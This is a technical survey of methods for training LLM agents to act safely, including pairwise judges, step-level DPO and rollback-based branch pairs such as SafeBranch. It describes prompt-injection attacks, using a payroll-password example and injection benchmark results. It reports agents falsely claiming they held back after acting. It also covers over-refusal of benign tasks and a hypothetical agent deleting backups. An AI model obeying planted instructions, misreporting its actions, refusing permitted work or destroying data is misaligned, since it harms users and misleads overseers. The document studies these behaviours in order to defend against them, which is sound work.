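ToolEmu's safety score depends on which risky calls the agent executed without permission and how much harm they were likely to do, but not on when the agent made them. Timing matters in attacks such as *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose a web page contains instructions to open a payroll system and enter a password. One agent refuses as soon as it reads them. Another opens the payroll system and refuses only when it reaches the login form. Both runs end in a refusal and neither leaks the password, so a judge that sees them separately may call both acceptable. If it does, both runs get the same reward, and training doesn't favor the earlier refusal.

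A single score could in principle capture the difference, for example 1 for the early refusal and 0.4 for the late abort. But the judge would have to apply the scale consistently, which is hard. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended tasks such as travel planning and found that a judge's scores for good attempts bunched together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9. In the example it analyzed, repeated scores for the same attempt varied about as much as scores for different attempts.

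Agents also sometimes take an action they shouldn't and then claim they held back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks where they should have refused or asked for clarification, and found this behavior in 115 runs, or 2.6%. GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of runs where the task involved changing something, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. A judge that saw only the final reply would have passed all 115 runs, but checking the tool calls as well caught 98 of them.

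*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a Microsoft Research system that shows a judge two complete attempts at once. The agent writes a plan, then an explicit safety check if it chooses to, and then calls a tool, gives its answer or refuses. It refuses through a tool call that ends the run.

For each training task the agent makes four attempts. The judge, GPT-4o, compares them in pairs and decides which is better or declares a tie. The wins then become a reward:

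$$r(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(\tau_i, \tau_j),$$

where $P$ is 1 if attempt $\tau_i$ beats $\tau_j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each attempt thus earns between 0 and 3 points. Agarwal and colleagues add up to 2 points for correct formatting and subtract a penalty for long turns. An online reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then makes attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. In contrast to DPO on a fixed dataset, the model keeps generating new attempts as it changes, so the comparisons stay close to on-policy.

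In one example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. An attempt that finds and reads a research file scores 2.5 points, a refusal scores 2, and two answers from memory score 1 and 0.5. The research attempt and the refusal are both above the average of 1.5, so training reinforces both. The refusal ranks second even though, under the judge's instructions, the agent should not refuse benign tasks.

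### What the pairwise judge added

To test whether comparing attempts helps, Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that saw one attempt at a time. They tested the trained models on AgentHarm, which pairs malicious requests with similar benign ones, and on Agent Security Bench, which contains prompt injections.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | Single-attempt judge | Pairwise judge |
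|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful tasks | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Harm score | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Harm score when not refusing | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Refusal of benign tasks | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Benign task score when not refusing | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Success of injections in the user's prompt | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Success of injections in tool results | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Benign completion, Agent Security Bench | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

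The pairwise version was clearly safer, though it also refused more benign tasks and completed fewer of them on Agent Security Bench. Some of its advantage may therefore come from refusing more readily. Refusals can't explain all of it, because the pairwise version also did better on the benign tasks it accepted.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, but their ablation also changed the number of reward levels. The single-attempt judge could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", which gives two levels, while the pairwise reward has seven, from 0 to 3 in steps of a half. If all four attempts are "appropriate", the single-attempt judge gives the agent nothing to learn from. A judge that scored each attempt from 0 to 10 would have been a fairer comparison. The benchmarks don't isolate timing either, because they measure how often agents refuse or do harm but not how far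 an agent got before it refused. In one training run, the pairwise judge picked the first attempt shown about 60% of the time. Random ordering keeps this bias from favoring one kind of attempt, but the bias still adds noise.

The explicit safety check made a bigger difference to refusals than the pairwise judge did. Without the check, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks after training, compared with 87% for the full system. Injections in the user's prompt also succeeded more often (0.49 against 0.42), although injections in tool results succeeded less often (0.24 against 0.33). Without any training, adding the safety check and the refusal tool to GPT-4o raised its refusal of harmful tasks from zero to 92%. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote a safety check on only 0.1% of its turns after training, so the check can't explain much of that model's improvement.

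Training made Phi-4 less safe. It refused 88% of harmful tasks, down from 94%, and its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. Injections in the user's prompt succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%, and injections in tool results succeeded 39% of the time, up from 28%. Phi-4 also refused fewer benign tasks, 19% instead of 43%. The judge's instructions favor helpful completion in borderline cases, so this is roughly the expected result for a model that began by refusing too much. After training, all three models refused 87% to 89% of harmful tasks and had harm scores of 0.08 or 0.09, regardless of where they started. MOSAIC seems to move models toward the judge's balance between safety and helpfulness, which makes a very cautious model less safe.

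AgentHarm's benign tasks may be too easy to reveal a loss of skill. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that SFT on the AgentAlign safety dataset cut Qwen3-4B's score on a multi-turn tool-use test from 64% to 17%. AgentAlign's developers had reported little loss on AgentHarm's benign tasks. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of this harder kind, MOSAIC raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 21.0% to 28.5%.

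### One reward for the whole attempt

A pairwise judge can detect that one agent refused earlier than another, but its reward still applies to the whole attempt. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) points out that GRPO gives every turn and token of an attempt the same credit.

In the payroll example, suppose the other three attempts obey the planted instruction to the end. The late abort beats all of them and earns 3 points. If the formatting and length rewards are equal, training then makes every step of it more likely, including the step that opened the payroll system. Now suppose the other three refuse at once. The same late abort earns 0, and training makes every step of it less likely, including the decision to stop.

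Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, separate the effect of a single step from everything else in the reward. Let $V(c_t)$ be the expected reward from a history (with no penalty term this time), and let $Q(c_t, a_t)$ be the expected reward after the agent takes action $a_t$ there. Then

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R - Q(c_t, a_t)}_{\text{later chance}} + \underbrace{Q(c_t, a_t) - V(c_t)}_{\text{effect of this action}} + \underbrace{V(c_t) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{earlier history}}.$$

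Suppose attempts at the disk-space task earn an average reward of 0.6. An agent has already deleted the backups, which lowered its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.2. It now stops and tells the user what happened, which raises its expected reward to 0.4, and it receives 0.4. The attempt as a whole scores 0.2 below average, even though stopping and telling the user raised the expected reward by 0.2. Training on the total reward would therefore discourage the agent from admitting the deletion.

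The same difficulty applies to Plaut's scores. Average safety rose from 1.35 to 2.39, but agents could have improved by stopping before doing anything or by working normally until they reached the risky call. The drop in helpfulness suggests that many stopped early, though the scores don't show at which step their behavior changed.

*ArenaFlow* (2026) keeps the ranking of complete attempts and then tries to assign credit to smaller parts of each one. Li and colleagues instead have the agent make several attempts from the same history. The third term is then the same for every attempt and cancels out when they are compared, although later chance events still affect the comparison. *SafeBranch* (2026) applies the same idea to preference pairs, with the preferred and rejected actions following exactly the same state and history.

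## Comparing two actions from the same history

A *branch pair* consists of one history and two outputs that follow it, one preferred and one rejected. The shared history includes the request and all the agent's thoughts, actions and tool results before the *branching step* $k$. In the disk-space task, the history might contain 13 harmless actions and end with a folder listing. At step 14, the agent asks the user about the backups in the preferred output and deletes them in the rejected one.

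Researchers use the phrase "step-level" for pairs that differ in how much follows the branching step:

| Form | What both outputs follow | What DPO compares |
|---|---|---|
| Action pair | The history $c_k$ | One action at step $k$ against another |
| Continuation pair | The history $c_k$ | Everything from step $k$ to the end |
| Complete attempts with a shared opening | The user's request | Everything from step 1, with the first $k-1$ steps identical |

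### What cancels and what doesn't

Take two complete attempts with a shared opening. Before step $k$, both contain the same action after the same history, so $\Delta_t^w = \Delta_t^l$ whatever the model's parameters are. These terms cancel in the margin, which leaves

$$m = \sum_{t=k}^{T_w} \Delta_t^{w} - \sum_{t=k}^{T_l} \Delta_t^{l}.$$

Terms that are equal for all parameters also have equal gradients, so the opening drops out of the gradient too:

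$$\nabla_\theta m = \sum_{t=k}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid c_t^w) - \sum_{t=k}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid c_t^l).$$

Ordinary DPO gives two complete attempts with a shared opening the same margin and gradient as their continuations alone. The 13 harmless steps before the deletion therefore contribute nothing to the gradient.

The proof holds only if the two openings match token for token and have equal weight. DMPO doesn't meet the second condition, because its weights depend on the length of the attempt. With $\gamma = 0.9$, step 5 has a weight of 0.61 in a 20-step attempt and 0.57 in a 15-step one, so the opening doesn't fully cancel from the margin. Adding an SFT loss on the whole preferred attempt also trains the opening. Even when the opening cancels, training can change the agent's earlier behavior, because the same parameters produce every action.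 For example, an update at step 14 can change what the agent does at step 3.

Later steps don't cancel, even when they look the same. Suppose both attempts check the free space at step 15 with the same command. One history contains a question and the user's reply, and the other contains a deletion, so DPO makes the command more likely after the question and less likely after the deletion. If each attempt has 20 steps, a continuation pair has seven actions on each side, and the deletion gets only a seventh of the downward push, instead of all of it as in an action pair.

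Action pairs can also be interpreted in terms of reinforcement learning. *GPO* (2025) contains a theorem for pairs in which the reference model produced both actions and the label depends on their *advantages*, $A = Q(c_t, a_t) - V(c_t)$ in the notation used for RTPO. For such pairs, the best policy under step-level DPO maximizes the log-probabilities of the reference model's actions, weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$. The theorem does not cover corrections written by a stronger model.

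### One update with numbers

Suppose the agent has four options at step 14, each with an adjustable score and the reference probability shown in the table below. The trainer uses an action pair with asking as the preferred action and deleting as the rejected one, and sets $\beta = 0.1$.

The gradient of $\log \pi(\text{ask}) - \log \pi(\text{delete})$ with respect to the scores is $+1$ for asking, $-1$ for deleting and 0 for every other action. At the start the margin is zero, so the weight on this gradient is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. With a learning rate of 10, far higher than anyone would use on a real model, the first update raises the score for asking by 0.5 and lowers the one for deleting by 0.5.

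| | Before | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the backups | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.335 |
| Delete the backups | 0.600 | 0.439 | 0.286 |
| Clear a cache | 0.200 | 0.241 | 0.253 |
| Anything else | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.600 |

After one update, the agent still deletes more often than it asks. The second update raises the margin above $\log 6$, or about 1.79, so asking becomes more likely than deleting. By contrast, training on a whole-trajectory pair could produce a margin of 1 by changing each of 40 log-probabilities by 0.025, which would leave the probability of deletion at 0.585.

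In this example, clearing the cache becomes slightly more likely, whereas SFT on the question would have lowered its score. Real actions share tokens and parameters, so their scores move less independently than they do here.

DPO starts in a different direction from SFT only if the trainer selects the rejected action, as in the pair above, rather than sampling it at random from the reference model. Chen and Yuille proved that with random sampling, the average first DPO step in the scores is the SFT step multiplied by $\beta/2$. In this example, both steps would change the four scores in the proportions $+0.9$, $-0.6$, $-0.2$ and $-0.1$.

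### Step-DPO and mathematical reasoning

Step-level pairs became popular in mathematics before researchers applied them to agents. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) observed that most wrong solutions contain their first error somewhere in the middle. Rejecting the whole solution therefore penalizes the correct steps before the error too.

Their procedure starts with the model's own wrong solutions, written as numbered steps. A person or GPT-4 finds the first incorrect step, which becomes the rejected output. The model then makes several new attempts, continuing from the correct steps before the error. The preferred output is only the first new step of an attempt that reaches the right answer. Because faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer, a person or GPT-4 may also check that step. Each action in the resulting pair is a step of reasoning.

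With 5,000 training examples, ordinary DPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MATH from 54.8% to 55.0%, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. For the 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 61.7% before training, 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The larger model's results are better evidence, because the difference between the two methods on the smaller model is only about 40 of the 5,000 test problems. The source of the correction also affected accuracy, which reached only 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the preferred steps for the smaller model.

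Step-DPO is now mostly of historical interest. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) replaced its focus on the first error with rewards for every step. Another successor, Step-Controlled DPO, generates errors at chosen steps, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which extends the idea to agents. It intervenes on individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs that step with a validated correction.

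A trainer can return to an earlier point in a written mathematical solution by cutting the text, but returning an agent to the point before it deleted files also requires restoring those files.

### IPR and the value of a step

Weimin Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) brought step-level comparison to agents with the IPR method, described in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*. (Wei Xiong, who led the work on mathematics agents in an earlier section, is a different researcher.) They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on successful GPT-4 trajectories. They then placed the agent at each step of an expert trajectory and let it act from there to the end.

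To decide whether the agent's action was worse than the expert's, IPR estimates the value of each. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned agent, the *scorer*, continues the task $N$ times after the action, and the estimate is the average final reward:

$$\hat{Q}(c_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

The experiments used $N = 5$. IPR creates a pair if the agent's action scores lower than the expert's by more than a threshold and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower reward. IPR's loss on these pairs is called "step-DPO", but it compares the expert's whole continuation with the agent's.

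The average reward over five rollouts is a rough estimate. On ALFWorld, where each reward is 0 or 1, it can only change in steps of 0.2. The threshold was 0.5, so the expert's action needed at least three more successes out of five than the other action. On WebShop the threshold was 0.01, so almost any difference was enough. Xiong and colleagues checked the order of their WebShop pairs against a hand-designed scoring rule and found up to 82% agreement. That check used a threshold of 0.35, so the pairs used in training may have been noisier.

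The estimate also depends on the scorer's skill, and any flaw in the final reward carries over into it. If the reward in the disk-space task measures only free space, more rollouts would make the estimates more precise, but the deletion would still score higher.

IPR trains on the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{whole attempts}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{continuations}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

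The first and second losses make different comparisons only if the two whole attempts begin differently, because of the cancellation above. The SFT term directly raises the probability of the successful attempt, while DPO may not raise it.

| Average reward | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
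| IPR without continuation pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| IPR without whole-attempt pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| IPR without the SFT loss | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

IPR also outperformed ETO by 2.3 to 5.8 points with three other base models on WebShop and InterCodeSQL, a test in which the agent queries a database. Removing the continuation pairs hurt performance more than removing the whole-attempt pairs, but removing the SFT loss hurt most. The scores for IPR and ETO come from each method's best round. IPR's first round scored below ETO's best on all three tests, and its fifth was worse than its fourth. IPR also took three times as long to train as ETO. With a learned model predicting step values instead of rollouts, IPR scored 68.9 on WebShop and kept less than half of its advantage over ETO.

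Like IPR, Agentic-DPO (2026) places the agent at each step of an expert trajectory, but it doesn't use rollouts. It samples four possible next actions from the current agent, discards any that are equivalent to the expert's, and pairs the expert's action with the most probable of the rest, which it treats as the rejected action. The pair includes nothing after these two actions, so the trainer never executes the rejected one. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 41.4% of the time, about twice the rate of ETO or SFT. GRPO reached 40.0%, but each of its training steps took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO.

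Some of Agentic-DPO's advantage could come from showing the model each action in several formats. But without the extra formats, the 2-billion-parameter model still scored 88.0% on StableToolBench, compared with 85.3% for ETO. A bigger concern for safety training is that Agentic-DPO treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. If the expert asks about the backups and the agent would clear a cache, clearing the cache becomes the rejected action, even if it is safe.

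### Branching during reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning can use shared histories without a fixed set of pairs. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Tree-GRPO, which starts several attempts at a task and then grows new branches from randomly chosen steps. In its default setting, it makes two complete attempts and adds two branches to each. Branches start halfway through on average, so the six resulting attempts take about as much computation as four made from scratch. Training compares the final rewards within each tree and across all trees.

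Ji and colleagues showed that the comparison within a tree resembles step-level DPO. They assume that only two continuations are possible from a given history, a winning one with probability $p_w$ and reward 1, and a losing one with probability $p_l = 1 - p_w$ and reward 0. Both methods then have a gradient of the form

$$w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_w - \nabla_\theta \log p_l\big).$$

The weight $w$ is $p_w p_l$ for Tree-GRPO and $p_l$ for DPO with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. If the agent takes the winning continuation 10% of the time, the weights are 0.09 and 0.9. An online method learns slowly from good behavior it rarely samples, while a prepared pair can supply that behavior every time. The assumption also excludes any continuation outside the pair, so probability can't move there from the winning continuation, though it can in ordinary DPO.

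On questions that require combining facts from several searches, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 36.8% exact answers when trained with Tree-GRPO, compared with 31.8% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model improved less, from 36.4% to 37.8%. Part of the smaller model's gain came from more efficient sampling, since it reached 33.8% when it learned only from comparisons across trees. Adding comparisons within trees raised its score to 36.8%.

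*BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead branches near the end of an attempt. It cuts off the last step and samples new continuations. If they all have the same outcome as the original, it may cut one or two steps further back and try again. It keeps a branch only if the outcome changes from failure to success or the reverse.

Unlike DPO on a branch pair, BranPO also trains the model on the shared history. If one continuation earns 1 and the other 0, the history gets their average, 0.5, and BranPO compares that with the averages from other attempts at the same task. Each continuation is trained on its own reward, so in this example training pushes the model toward the successful continuation and away from the failed one, much as DPO does.

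The main comparison used four sets of search questions and a language model as judge. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.2% accuracy with BranPO and 62.1% with GRPO, while Qwen3-4B averaged 71.0% and 68.1%. Tree-GRPO did worse than GRPO on both models, with 61.0% and 64.0% respectively. On ALFWorld, agents trained with BranPO completed 93.6% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. BranPO's training steps took about as long as GRPO's because its extra sampling left less data to process in each update.

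Branching late suits search tasks, where an agent often has the evidence it needs and then misreads it. It suits the disk-space task less well. If the deletion is at step 14 of 20, going back three steps only reaches step 18, so BranPO could compare different final reports but couldn't compare deleting with asking. For ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues divided each attempt into four segments and went back one segment at a time. In a 20-step attempt, the second cut would come after step 10, early enough to replace the deletion.

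### When local credit is not enough

More local credit was not always better in several of these results. IPR got worse on all three tests without its whole-attempt pairs. Tree-GRPO's training collapsed when it used only comparisons within trees and each tree had few branches. With six branches per tree instead of two, the same comparisons beat GRPO by 3.2 points. Branching at individual tokens instead of complete steps cut the 3-billion-parameter model's score to 22.2%, below GRPO's 31.8%. Local comparisons seem to help when they divide the attempt at a meaningful decision and the trainer has enough samples to label them accurately.

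An agent can also recover from an early mistake. In one of BranPO's examples, an agent looking for an Argentine governor wrongly concluded that the name in the question was misspelled, then searched again and found the answer. Zhao and colleagues cut attempts just before the final answer and sampled 32 continuations from each. The chance that at least one succeeded was 10 to 25 percentage points higher than the success rate of a single continuation. Taking the best of 32 would help almost any agent that behaves randomly, so this doesn't measure how often agents recover, but it does show that the same history can lead to success or failure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that "precise credit assignment is not essential" as long as training concentrates on decisions that change the outcome.

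That conclusion is less reassuring for safety, because a search agent can issue another query, but an agent that has deleted the only backups may have no way to restore them. To prevent the deletion, training should compare two actions at the step where it happens.

However, the agent in the numerical example still deletes the backups 29% of the time after two updates. The pair also doesn't teach the agent to stop and tell the user after a deletion, because the history in the pair ends before the deletion. Agentic-DPO has the same limitation because it builds pairs only from histories that appear in expert trajectories. Training an agent to recover requires pairs that begin after something has gone wrong.

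The pair also doesn't teach the agent to finish the task. If the user replies that last year's backups can go but this year's must stay, the agent has to delete the right ones, check the free space and report accurately. A continuation pair can include these steps, but it again spreads the training signal over more steps and makes the label depend more on chance.

Some harms build up over many actions. Suppose the disk holds thirty nightly backups and the agent deletes them one at a time, checking the free space after each. Deleting the first or second is probably reasonable. By the time one backup remains, the user has lost a month of earlier versions, but comparing the choice to delete one more file with the choice to leave it alone might show only a small difference at any single step.

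## Building branch pairs by rolling back the environment

A branch pair requires two different actions from exactly the same history, which separate attempts at a task rarely produce. Suppose two attempts at the disk-space task agree with probability 0.8 at each of the first 13 steps. They then share a history at step 14 only $0.8^{13}$, or about 5.5%, of the time. One attempt must also delete the backups while the other asks about them, which happens 12% of the time given the earlier probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. About one pair of attempts in 150 would therefore contain a branch pair. The real rate would be lower, because the history includes the agent's thoughts, and two attempts seldom word them identically. Making the agent less random doesn't help much, since attempts that agree more often before step 14 also tend to agree at step 14.

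*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often attempts at the same task overlap. A 1.5-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each task in ALFWorld and WebShop. At least 90% of its steps began in a state that another step in those eight attempts also reached, but only 19% of steps in ALFWorld and 9% in WebShop also shared the four preceding states. The count ignores the agent's wording, so identical histories must be even rarer. When He and colleagues trained only on steps with matching histories, the training failed.

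### Matching attempts that reached the same state

A trainer can use a looser match that requires only that two attempts reached the same state. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this for an agent that fills in web forms. A guardrail program marks each step as a pass or a fail. The trainer groups steps that have the same web address, page contents and goal, then pairs every passing action in a group with every failing one. For instance, if the goal calls for high priority, setting the field to "High" is the preferred action and setting it to "Low" is the rejected one.

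The prompt in each pair contains a screenshot, the page contents and the goal, but no earlier actions. This makes a true branch pair for an agent that sees only the current page, but if the agent remembers earlier steps, the missing history may be what made an action safe. Suppose the user has already agreed to let the agent delete the backups in one attempt, and the agent hasn't asked in another. Both attempts show the same folder listing. The guardrail passes the deletion in the first attempt and fails it in the second, so Verma's code would pair the deletion with itself, which gives a gradient of zero. It would be worse to pair the authorized deletion, as the preferred action, with a different action that failed. The prompt doesn't include the user's permission, so the agent would learn to delete without asking.

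In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also match states, partly because live websites limit requests and require logins, which makes repeated attempts difficult. They treat two pages as the same if the addresses match and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same actions since the address last changed. They merge matching pages to turn a set of attempts into a tree. Where the tree branches, they label the action with the higher estimated reward as preferred.

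The tree also reveals contradictory labels. If a trainer labels every step by the outcome of its attempt, clicking a sort button on the same page can count as correct in one attempt and incorrect in another. Chen and colleagues found such conflicts in 39% and 27% of their two datasets. When they trained with KTO, a method that learns from single outputs marked good or bad, replacing outcome labels with labels from the tree raised success from 27.1% to 34.4% on 300 tasks from real websites, and from 72.9% to 77.6% on 50 shopping tasks.

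The TGPO paper reports a 6.5-point gap between TGPO and a DPO baseline that already used step-level labels. Verma cites this number as the drop in success rate from pairing whole attempts, which the comparison doesn't measure. The KTO results are better evidence for Verma's point, although KTO doesn't use pairs.

Ignoring history can also lower success rates. When He and colleagues compared all actions from the same state regardless of what came before, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell from 92.1% to 88.8%, but on WebShop, with a memory of only two steps, it rose slightly.

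### Asking again at a recorded step

A trainer can get a pair of actions with exactly the same history from a single recorded attempt by cutting the record just before a step and asking the model for another action. Agentic-DPO does this along expert trajectories. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score an agent's individual steps, produces rejected actions in the same way. If the model's action differs from the recorded correct action, the two form a candidate pair. This method can't capture errors that spread over several steps, because the history before each action is always correct.

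Asking the model the same question again will probably produce the same unsafe answer, so the trainer has to change what the model sees to get a safe action. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) deals with harmful requests whose parts are spread over a conversation. It gives the same base model a condensed view of the task in which the danger is easier to recognize, samples several actions, and keeps those that are safe and executable and that end the harmful task. The training data combine these actions with the original history.

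*SafeBranch* applied re-asking to SafetyALFRED, a set of recorded household tasks. At each of 736 steps with a hazard, the agent gave one action with a hint naming the type of hazard and one without. A step produced a pair when the hinted answer matched the recorded safe action and the plain answer didn't. This gave 506 pairs, of which a GPT-4o judge kept 367. Two of the five types of hazard, spoiled food and falls, produced no pairs.

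This method takes little compute because it doesn't run an environment. But the trainer can't see what the new action would have done. If the agent proposes moving the backups to an external drive, the record may not show whether the drive has enough space. The trainer therefore needs either a recorded safe answer to compare the new action with or a judge who can predict the result.

### Restoring the environment as well as the text

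*Rollback* restores the environment along with the text, so the agent can carry out the new action and continue from there. If only the text were restored, the agent's history might show backups that no longer exist.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rollback system for coding agents. The system runs each attempt in a small virtual machine and saves the whole file system after every turn, along with the matching conversation. Saving only the working folder would miss changes such as newly installed packages. Each snapshot stores only the parts of the disk that changed. Every branch writes to its own copy, so several continuations can start from one point without interfering with each other.

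SPROUT forbids background processes, so all the state that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk and the machine's memory doesn't need to be saved. It saves only between turns because an agent may request several tool calls at once, and a snapshot taken partway through them wouldn't match any point in the conversation from which the agent could continue. The experiments measured coding ability, not safety. After training with these branches, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model solved 84.3% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, compared with 74.5% after ordinary GRPO.

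Restoring a virtual machine's snapshot doesn't undo changes outside the machine. If an agent updates a remote database and writes a local report about the update, restoring the snapshot removes the report but leaves the database changed. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this with *compensating actions*, which undo earlier remote changes. For a database, the system saves the original values before each update so that it can write them back. Some actions can't be undone this way, such as sending an email that someone has already read. Holding an action for approval before it takes effect avoids this problem.

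After a rollback, Planarian also gives the agent information about earlier outcomes so that the agent doesn't repeat a mistake. A trainer using Planarian to build branch pairs would have to remove this information, because it would give the two actions different histories.

Simulated tools make restoration much easier. In ToolEmu, cutting the transcript back to an earlier step restores nearly all of the environment's state. *StepGuard* (2026), which also uses a simulated environment, keeps the part of an unsafe attempt before the risky action and generates two new continuations, one that refuses and one that recognizes the risk and finishes the task safely. It uses this data to train guardrail models that check agents, not to train the agents themselves.

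| Construction | What the two actions share | What the trainer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching states | The current page or scene | Many recorded attempts | An action's safety may depend on the missing history |
| Asking again | The full history | A recorded attempt and a way to judge new actions | The new action never runs |
| Rollback | The full history and the environment's state | An environment that can return to an earlier state | Some effects lie outside the environment |

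For an action pair, rollback and asking again can produce identical training examples, but rollback also lets the trainer check whether the correction works and whether the agent still finishes the task.

### SafeBranch on a fan-cleaning task

*SafeBranch* applies rollback to safety. Its agent, Qwen3-VL-32B, controls a simulated household robot in IS-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks have explicit safety rules. In one task, the agent must use a paper towel and water from the sink to clean a dusty electric fan that is running.

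The agent turns on the sink, soaks the towel and proposes wiping the fan. Before the simulator executes the action, a program checks it against the task's safety rules. One rule requires the fan to be off, so the program flags a fire hazard. GPT-4o, acting as a critic, then receives the image, the history and the violated rule. Its feedback is to turn the fan off before wiping it.

The simulator returns to the state before the proposed wipe, and the same agent chooses again with the feedback in its prompt. This time it turns the fan off. The critic specifies the correction, but the agent writes the action and a sentence of reasoning itself. The preferred output is therefore closer to on-policy than a correction written by GPT-4o would be, although the agent might never have produced it without the feedback.

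The agent then wipes the fan and declares the task finished, but a second check finds that the sink is still on. The critic attributes this to a missing final step, and the agent turns the sink off. The run has now produced two branch pairs, and neither correction required undoing an action. For other hazards, the critic may trace the problem to an earlier step, such as putting an object in the wrong place. The simulator then returns to the state before that step, and the agent replaces the step and everything after it.

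Next, the researchers remove the feedback from the training prompt. Both outputs now follow the same image, instructions and list of earlier actions:

- The rejected output observes that the towel is wet and the fan dusty, and wipes the fan.
- The preferred output explains that wiping a running fan with a wet towel is dangerous, and turns it off.

If the feedback stayed in the prompt, the agent could learn to act safely only when someone warns it, and a separate test confirmed this. SPROUT likewise removes its review hints before training.

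GPT-4o then judges and filters the pairs. The preferred action must make sense from the original history alone, work in the restored state without hindering the task, and fix the safety problem. The first condition excludes corrections that rely on facts only the critic mentioned. The researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of them.

Training begins with a brief round of SFT on the preferred actions, so that the agent can produce them without feedback. The resulting model is the reference model for the last stage, which is DPO on the action pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. The researchers call this Branch Preference Optimization, but it uses the standard DPO loss.

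### From 853 violations to 475 pairs

The researchers ran 608 attempts at four temperature settings, which control how random the agent's choices are. The safety checks found 853 violations, 268 before an action ran and 585 only at the end of a task, so checking individual actions alone would have missed most of them.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Safety violations | 853 |
| Extracted pairs | 753 |
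| After merging duplicates | 743 |
| After the judge's filter | 675 |
| After the researchers' review | 633 |
| From training tasks only | 475 |

The last drop comes from setting aside 158 pairs from the tasks reserved for testing, not from poor quality. In 67 of the 743 candidates, the "correction" exactly repeated the rejected action, so the agent sometimes ignored the feedback. The judge caught 60 of these, and the researchers removed the other seven.

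The researchers also trained agents on the pairs left at different stages of filtering. Most of the improvement in safety and task success appeared only with the final set. This effect is surprisingly large, given that the filters removed only 16% of the extracted pairs. However, each result comes from a single training run.

In the same amount of time, rollback with feedback produced about 5.2 times as many usable pairs as repeatedly running the agent and looking for a safe and an unsafe action at the same step. GPT-4o judged the pairs from both methods. Only the rollback method gave the agent feedback, so some of the gain may come from the feedback. Restoring the state and sampling again without feedback would show how much comes from rollback alone.

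Collecting the data took 64.2 GPU-hours, 1,132 calls to GPT-4o for feedback, and 743 calls for the judge. Training took another 2.9 GPU-hours.

The method depends on exact restoration of the environment and explicit safety rules, and IS-Bench provides both. A software trainer could restore a disk from a snapshot, but someone would still have to write the rule that protects the backups. The office benchmark's lists of authorized changes could serve as such rules. For physical robots, the researchers suggest that a person could stop an unsafe action before it happens and supply a safe alternative for the same scene. They recommend collecting examples of irreversible hazards in simulation or stopping the hazardous actions before execution.

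### Branch pairs against complete attempts

The benchmark has 161 tasks, 110 of which have safety risks. The researchers used 78 of these for training and the other 32 for testing. They compared branch pairs with two kinds of whole-trajectory pair, keeping the base model, the DPO objective and the amount of data the same. One kind paired a safe attempt by the agent with an unsafe one. The other also required both attempts to complete the task.

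| Version of the agent | Task success | Safe success | Safety conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
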